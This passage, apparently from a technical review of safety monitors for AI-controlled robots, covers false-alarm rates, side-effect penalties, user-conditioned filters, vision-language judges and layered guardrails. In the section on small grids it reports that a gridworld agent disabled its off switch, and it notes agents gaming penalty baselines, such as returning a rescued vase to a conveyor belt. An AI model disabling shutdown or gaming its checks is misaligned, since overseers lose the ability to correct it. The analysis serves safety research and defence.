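Such false alarms gradually disappear as the data grow, and misses never occur if the gap is real. Garov and Chaudhuri show that designers can work out in advance how much data they need if they also know a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread. If designers don't know the gap, it is also enough to know a limit on how abruptly the probability of familiar or novel inputs can change, as long as the two kinds of input do not overlap.

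These assumptions may explain why novelty detectors often do well in tests. Fang and colleagues note that many benchmarks pair very different images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of textures. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may also have helpful properties. But a designer who relies on a 5 °C gap makes a claim about every hazard, including those nobody has thought of. That claim is much shorter than a list of harms, but it can be wrong, as it is for the papers on the desk, where the gap is zero.

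### One true alarm in 112

Even a monitor that detects most harms can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, about one in 112, are true.

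In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Better detection hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught every harm, only one alarm in 101 would be true. At the original detection rate, half of the alarms would be true only if the monitor flagged about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

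Whether one in 112 is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot pauses for two seconds and looks again, 112 alarms take less than four minutes, which is worth spending to prevent an injury. If each alarm calls a person who needs five minutes to investigate, 112 alarms take more than nine hours. A person who has found nothing wrong a hundred times in a row may also stop looking carefully or switch the monitor off, as one pilot warned about Auto GCAS.

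A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it also catches 90% of harms and flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the first. If the robot stops only when both raise an alarm, 81 of the 100 harms in the example are still flagged, along with about 100 harmless actions, so nearly half of the alarms are true. However, two novelty alarms would probably both react to the purple lamp, so requiring both would remove few of the false alarms, and the robot would still miss every harm that either alarm missed.

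### Harms that trip an existing check

A monitor can catch an unlisted harm if the harm changes an observed signal in a way the monitor already treats as suspect. The change must also come early enough for the fallback to help.

The robot from the previous section moves a lamp whose cord is caught around another object. Nobody has listed caught cords as a hazard, but the designers have limited the pull on the arm to 20 newtons to protect its motors. If the cord is wrapped 30 cm up a 15 kg plant pot with a base 30 cm wide, the pot tips over at about 74 newtons, so the arm stops long before that happens. But a 1.5 kg glass pitcher with a base 10 cm wide and the cord 20 cm up tips over at less than 4 newtons. The monitor measures the pull in both cases but flags it only when it exceeds 20 newtons, so the arm doesn't stop before the pitcher falls.

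In the Cruise accident, the wheel check responded to a harm it was not designed for, but only after the car had dragged the woman for several seconds.

Designers can measure only one side of such a check in advance. Let f be the probability that the check stops a harmless action, and q the probability that it stops an unlisted harm in time. A month of ordinary operation gives a good estimate of f. It gives no estimate of q, because nobody has examples of the harm. The error bound does limit it:

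q ≤ f + TV

If the harm leaves the monitor's inputs unchanged, the total variation distance (TV) between the inputs from harmful and harmless actions is 0, so the check stops the harm no more often than it stops harmless actions by mistake.

Designers can raise q by observing more or by treating more of what they observe as suspect, for example by penalising every change to a room or having a language model assess the scene. Treating more as suspect usually raises f as well. A 3-newton limit would have saved the pitcher, but it would also stop the arm whenever a drawer was slightly stiff.

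The same method can work for the papers on the desk. If the monitor stops the robot when someone shouts, the woman can interrupt it after the first few sheets, even though nobody told the monitor about filing. The monitor needs a microphone and a rule about shouting, and the woman has to be in the room.

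## Substitutes for a complete list of harms

The woman who shouts at the robot gives it knowledge its designers lacked, that the order of her papers matters. Designers can try to get such knowledge before the damage starts. They can have the robot treat the present arrangement of a room as worth keeping, let a user specify at the start of a task what to avoid, or use a model trained on large amounts of text and images to contribute what people generally know about danger.

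### Penalising lost options

Suppose designers reward a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly, but forget about a vase beside the shortest route. If the robot knocks the vase over and breaks it, it can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes a penalty for losing access to states in this way, so the designers don't have to specify the vase as something to protect.

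They first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x, y) = max over policies of the average of γ^N

Here a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from x to y. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting there. If γ is slightly below 1, R also falls with the length of the journey. Relative reachability compares the state s after the robot's action with a baseline state s′, such as the one that would have followed if the robot had done nothing:

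d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max{ R(s′, y) − R(s, y), 0 }

The robot then maximises its task reward minus β × d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

If the robot can stand in ten places and the vase can be whole or broken, there are 20 states. With γ = 1, the robot can reach all 20 while the vase is whole but only ten once it is broken, so breaking it gives d = 0.5. If the robot loses one point per step and the detour around the vase takes four extra steps, it takes the detour whenever β is above 8.

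The penalty discourages the robot from breaking things but doesn't forbid it, so the robot can still break eggs to make an omelette, or break the vase while running an errand, if the reward for the task is high enough.

An older measure depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state. It gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability penalizes each further broken vase, but by quickly shrinking amounts. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can reach, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth only 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. This would help, but somebody would again have to judge what matters.

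### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline can create new problems. If the baseline is the robot's starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, whoever causes it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

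Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second simulated world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell from the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline and could incur a penalty at every step. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

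The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The comparison also has to include later effects, because putting a vase on the belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end.

This baseline still fails where doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the controller does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills, so the controller gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. The same problem arises with a humanoid robot in mid-stride, which would fall if its controller did nothing.

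### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in the robot's ability to pursue goals other than its task, a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward that the robot could collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

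penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

The robot maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty, where λ is again a weight.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Suppose each one gives every state in the vase example a random score between 0 and 1, and the robot can stay in whichever reachable state scores highest. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach 20 states, and the best one scores 0.952 on average. After the vase breaks, it can reach only ten, and the average best score is 0.909. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the score the robot can attain by about 4.5% on average. About half of the goals give their highest score to a state in which the vase is whole, so nobody needs to write a goal about vases.

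With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty is about 0.03. If each step of delay reduces the reward by 0.4%, as in those tests, a four-step detour reduces the present value of a task reward of 1 by about 0.016. This loss is smaller than the penalty, so the robot goes around the vase. The calculation leaves out the small penalties for ordinary movement.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses. This is meant to stop the robot from disabling its off switch, which would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty can also discourage improvements that people would welcome.

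### Evidence from small grids

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Both teams used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, one of their own and four from earlier work. With their full method, the agent planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model. It reached the goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. It also did not put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and it let a pallet reach the person waiting for it. An agent using a version of the method that learned without a model still disabled its off switch.

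Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact form of relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every pair of states. A modest problem with a million states has a trillion pairs. Attainable utility needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal, so it should scale better. Five random goals were enough in the tests.

Choosing the weight of the penalty is a less obvious difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight, β, in each world and kept the one with the best performance score, which included whether the agent had caused the side effect. The agent never saw this score, but the researchers could tune the penalty only because they knew which harm to look for. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large weight, λ, and lowering it until the robot does something useful. This needs no list of harms, but it doesn't guarantee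 that the first useful behaviour is harmless.

A newer approach adjusts the weight λ during operation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the value functions with arbitrary scoring functions and sets λ by conformal methods, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The rate can include kinds of outcome that nobody predicted, but somebody still has to recognise them when they occur. A long-run guarantee is also of limited use for a harm that must not happen even once.

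### What the penalties miss

A predictive monitor could use either penalty by blocking any action whose predicted penalty exceeds a limit. It would still depend on its state and dynamics model. If the state records where the vase is but not whether it is cracked, a cracked vase and a sound one are the same state, so cracking it incurs no penalty. A learned encoder might drop the vase, as the world model in the maze lost track of the block. Attainable utility penalizes a harm only if it also affects at least one auxiliary goal. If every goal depends only on the robot's position, breaking the vase incurs no penalty even when the state represents the vase perfectly.

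Both methods also measure the robot's abilities rather than people's. A robot that puts an old man's glasses on a high shelf loses no ability, because it can take them down again. Relative reachability with γ = 1 gives no penalty for stacking the papers on the desk if the robot remembers their original order, because it could restore them, even if it never does. It also gives no penalty for blocking a fire exit for ten minutes, because every state remains reachable afterwards.

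### Showing the robot what to avoid

A user may know about a hazard that the designers could not have foreseen. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user supply a picture of an unwanted outcome when the task starts. The filter converts the picture into a latent state c and measures how closely the robot's own latent state z resembles it:

l(z; c) = −similarity(p(z), p(c))

Here p is a small neural network, the projector, which the team trains to keep the features relevant to failure. The similarity is 1 when the projector's two outputs point in the same direction. This margin replaces the fixed failure classifier in a latent safety filter, and the safety value V(z; c) follows from the usual recursion. During training, the team treats any image in the robot's recordings as a possible constraint, so a single filter learns to avoid many outcomes.

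The designers use conformal calibration to set how similar something must be to the user's picture before the filter counts it as a failure. They collect pairs of images that people judge to show the same failure, and choose a similarity threshold that misses no more than an accepted share of those pairs. The guarantee covers only this judgement of similarity. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the safety value and assume that its learning errors are small.

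The first test of the method used a simulated car and pictures of 50 forbidden places. The method's balanced accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 96.5% for a filter trained to avoid one fixed place. Its fallback kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states where escape was possible, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter. Without the projector, accuracy fell to 75.5%, because similarity as measured by the world model alone was only weakly related to the distance between two cars.

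In a hardware test, a person steered a robot arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The team recorded 30 sweeps that brought the chocolates close to a forbidden region, then replayed them with the filter on. In fewer than 2% of the recorded states, the chocolates were closer to the region than the threshold allowed. AnySafe also had a higher success rate than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. When a picture showed a region between two of these, only AnySafe classified it as unsafe.

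The comparison gave AnySafe an advantage because the fixed filters had never learned the other regions. Every sweep also headed towards a hazard, so the sweeps provide little evidence about false alarms.

Agrawal and colleagues note that the method can adapt only to images that the world model saw in training, and that the projector needs detailed labels. The labels also restrict what a user can forbid. For the sweeping task, the labels were the chocolates' positions in the image, so the projector learned to compare positions. A user can therefore choose which part of the table to protect, but if the user supplied a picture of a melted chocolate, the filter would detect the chocolate's position and not that it had melted. Ensemble disagreement might show that the picture was unfamiliar, but it would not identify what the user objected to.

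To protect a vase in this way, the designers would need training images labelled to distinguish broken vases from whole ones. They would therefore have to think of the harm themselves in advance.

### Telling the robot what to avoid

It is easier to describe a hazard in words than to supply a picture of it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter that accepts an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle". The filter uses π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and language, to turn the instruction, two camera views and the arm's position into one list of numbers. A function trained on these numbers gives each proposed action a safety value. If the value is too low, the filter looks for a safe action close to the proposed one.

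Adding the rule to the robot's ordinary instructions would be simpler, but it may not work. When the researchers told π0.5 not to hit or grasp any object, it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

They tested the filter in 50 simulated scenes per task. The ordinary controller ignored the safety instruction. In the stacking tasks, the instruction specified which block to pick up next. The last column shows results for a version of the filter that received every object's exact position and a code for the constraint, so it did not have to interpret images or language.

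| Task and result | No filter | Filter with cameras and language | Filter with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: runs completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a collision | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stacking three blocks: only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 80% | 82% |
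| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Stacking four blocks: only correct blocks grasped | 0% | 64% | 94% |
| Stacking four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The filter clearly responded to the instruction but was far from reliable. In the wiping task, it removed most of the robot's usefulness and prevented few collisions. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the camera version loses spatial detail when it averages the model's output into one list. That may explain the wiping results, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter with exact positions had just as many collisions when the robot moved a block.

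In another test, each scene contained one object that the instruction named and one that it didn't. The controller steered the arm towards each in turn. A good filter would prevent contact with the named object and allow it with the other. In the table, every failure to touch the unnamed object counts as a false alarm.

| Task | Objects | Misses | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Used in training | 26% | 26% | 52% |
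| Moving a block | New | 52% | 40% | 92% |
| Wiping a table | Used in training | 38% | 44% | 82% |
| Wiping a table | New | 56% | 30% | 86% |

With new objects such as a moka pot, the block-moving filter's total score was close to the roughly 100% that a filter ignoring the instruction would get. New colours caused less trouble in the three-block stacking task, where the robot still grasped only the correct blocks in 82% of runs. That figure fell to 62% when the filter had to distinguish a cylinder from a cube of the same colour. These objects were new to the filter, but π0.5's training data probably included similar ones.

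Tabbara and colleagues also examined the failures. The arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. When two forbidden objects stood close together, avoiding one could push the arm into the other. The camera did not measure depth, so the filter could not always distinguish touching an object from passing in front of it. In some stacking runs, the filter moved the arm out of the camera's view or into a position from which it could not grasp the block.

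In the four-block task, the arm also hit blocks it had already stacked. The instruction named only the next block to grasp, so the filter had no basis for protecting the tower. A person who asks for the red block assumes the robot won't knock over the others.

The full filter was also too slow to keep up with the robot. The robot's controller makes 20 decisions a second, which leaves 50 ms for each. Interpreting the images and the instruction took about 42 ms, and searching for a safe action raised the total to around 220 ms. The simulator paused while the filter worked, but a real arm would have kept moving. A simpler version that switches straight to the fallback took about 43 ms. It was about as safe in most tests but completed fewer of the three-block stacks.

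### Asking a model with general knowledge

A household robot should avoid putting a soft toy on a hot stove even if neither its designers nor its user mentioned that hazard. Language and vision models may recognise such hazards because they have learned from text and images in which people describe many dangers. Designers could use such a model to judge scenes for a safety filter, either during operation or while labelling training data.

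Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven of these models on 500 images from simulated robot tasks, half of which showed a failure. Each prompt named one or two objects to avoid, such as a milk carton, and explained that touching, moving or toppling them counted as a failure. Selected results were:

| Model | Failures missed | Harmless scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 43.6% | 4.8% |
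| GPT-5.5 | 47.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.8% | 5.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 14.4% | 64.4% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy alone makes some of these results look better than they are. Cosmos v3 Super was right half the time because it called every scene harmless. RoboBrain2.0-32B missed the fewest failures, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless scenes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy, 75.8%, but Tabbara and colleagues conclude that even this model is not reliable enough to define failures for a filter in operation. They instead trained their own filter on distances calculated by the simulator.

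A sequence of ten images did not help, although it can show movement that a single image can't. Gemini detected only 37.6% of failures with the sequence. One reason may be that the models often misread basic facts about the scene. Gemini correctly identified what the gripper was holding 74% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 46%.

At the previous section's example rate of one failure in 10,000 scenes, Gemini's false-alarm rate of 4.8% means that only about one in 850 of its alarms would be true. Newer models may do better.

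The test also leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is thinking of harms nobody listed. The prompt told each model what to protect, so the results only show how well the models recognise a listed harm in a picture. Many of the pictures showed failures that had already happened, such as a bottle lying on its side, but a monitor needs to warn before the bottle falls. A judge that writes out its verdict may also be too slow to do that, because just interpreting a scene with π0.5 used most of the 50 ms available, and generating an answer takes more time.

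General knowledge has its own gaps. A model may have learned that swollen batteries catch fire and that people dislike broken vases, but it cannot infer from this that one woman files her papers by the order in which they lie on her desk. It also cannot measure the temperature of wax from an ordinary colour image, even if it has learned the exact temperature at which wax becomes dangerous.

### Combining the methods in layers

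If every method misses something, designers can use several. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots controlled by large pretrained models need separate safeguards that the controller cannot bypass, because different hazards require different knowledge and reaction speeds. A collision filter cannot detect the danger of handing someone a knife blade first, and a language model is too slow to stop an arm that is about to hit somebody. Training the controller to behave safely is useful, but on its own it leaves nothing to stop the robot when that training fails.

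One proposed design has two layers. The first monitors perception, plans and motor commands for signs of risk. The second has two gates. A decision gate can reject a plan or prompt the user for clarification, and an action gate corrects the motor commands just before the robot carries them out. Engineers can test and update each part separately.

The position paper illustrates this with a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer defines an area around the child that the robot must not enter. The action gate keeps the pan 1 m away, rather than the 0.3 m that would be enough to avoid a collision, and the robot takes a longer route and puts the pan down.

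This is a plausible solution to a hazard that the system has recognised. But if the monitoring layer doesn't recognise that the pan is hot, the decision gate approves the plan and the action gate keeps the pan only 0.3 m from the child. The two gates aren't independent safeguards against this hazard, because both rely on the same judgement. Sharing information between the layers makes the robot less likely to freeze, but it also lets one mistake pass through both gates.

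Kim, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the safeguards independent of the controller, including in their training data where possible. They concede that this is hard when the safeguards themselves use large pretrained models, because models from different companies may share training data and design choices. They call for ways to measure how much the resulting errors overlap. They support their case with examples and report no experiment that measures this overlap.

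The test of vision models shows how much the overlap matters. Gemini missed 109 of the 250 failures, and GPT-5.5 missed 118. A robot that stops when either model raises an alarm would miss about 51 failures, or 21%, if the models' mistakes were independent. If GPT-5.5 missed every failure that Gemini missed, the robot would miss 109, and adding GPT-5.5 would only add false alarms. The separate error rates are compatible with either result. Some overlap is likely because both models received the same images, so neither has a view of the point of contact when the gripper hides it.

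Designers can test whether safety layers share blind spots by running all the layers on the same recorded failures and counting how many get past every layer. If far more get through than would be expected if the layers missed failures independently, the layers share blind spots. Designers cannot use this test to tell whether the layers share a blind spot for a kind of hazard that nobody has recorded.

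For some hazards, the methods' design is enough to show that they share a blind spot. The table applies the methods to examples from earlier sections, assuming that each method uses an ordinary colour camera and works as intended.

| Hazard | Penalty on change | User's instruction | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase beside the route | Detects it if the state shows whether the vase is whole | Detects it if the user mentions it | Probably detects it |
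| Papers in a meaningful order | May detect it if the state includes the order | Detects it if the user mentions it | Probably misses it |
| Rice in an opaque bottle | Misses it | Can help if the user says the bottle is full | Can suspect it but not confirm it |
| Wax above 72 °C | Misses it | Cannot supply the temperature | Can suspect it but not confirm it |

The methods complement each other in the first two rows, where the camera shows what is at stake and the difficulty is knowing that it matters. In the last two rows, the camera does not show the danger. Layers that share the same inputs are equivalent to a single monitor with those inputs, so the proof that some harms cannot be flagged applies to all of them together. An infrared camera would help more with the wax than a third language model would. For the bottle, the user can add in a few words what they know about it, which is information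 that better image analysis cannot recover.

### How the substitutes compare

The methods differ in how much they ask of the user and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | Source of the missing knowledge | Needed at run time | Evidence | Main remaining misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The options that remain open if the robot does nothing | A state that registers the damage, and a forecast of doing nothing | Krakovna and colleagues: three main gridworlds | Temporary harms, and losses that affect people but not the robot |
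| Attainable utility preservation | The robot's ability to pursue auxiliary goals | The same forecast, and a value function for each goal | Turner and colleagues: five gridworlds | Harms that affect none of the auxiliary goals |
| AnySafe | A user's picture of the unwanted outcome | A picture similar to the training images | Agrawal and colleagues: a simulated car and 30 replayed sweeps on a real arm | Harms the user does not picture, and features the projector ignores |
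| Language-conditioned filter | A user's instruction | The instruction, two camera views and the arm's position | Tabbara and colleagues: simulation only, with collisions in 46% and 72% of runs | Whatever the user takes for granted, and many named objects too |
| Vision-language model as judge | Text and images from many people | A clear view and enough time to answer | Tabbara and colleagues: 500 simulated images, with 43.6% of failures missed by the most accurate model | Private preferences and invisible hazards, as well as many visible failures |
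| Layered guardrails | All the sources used by the separate layers | Layers that fail in different situations | Kim, Chen and colleagues: an argument from examples | Hazards that every layer misses |
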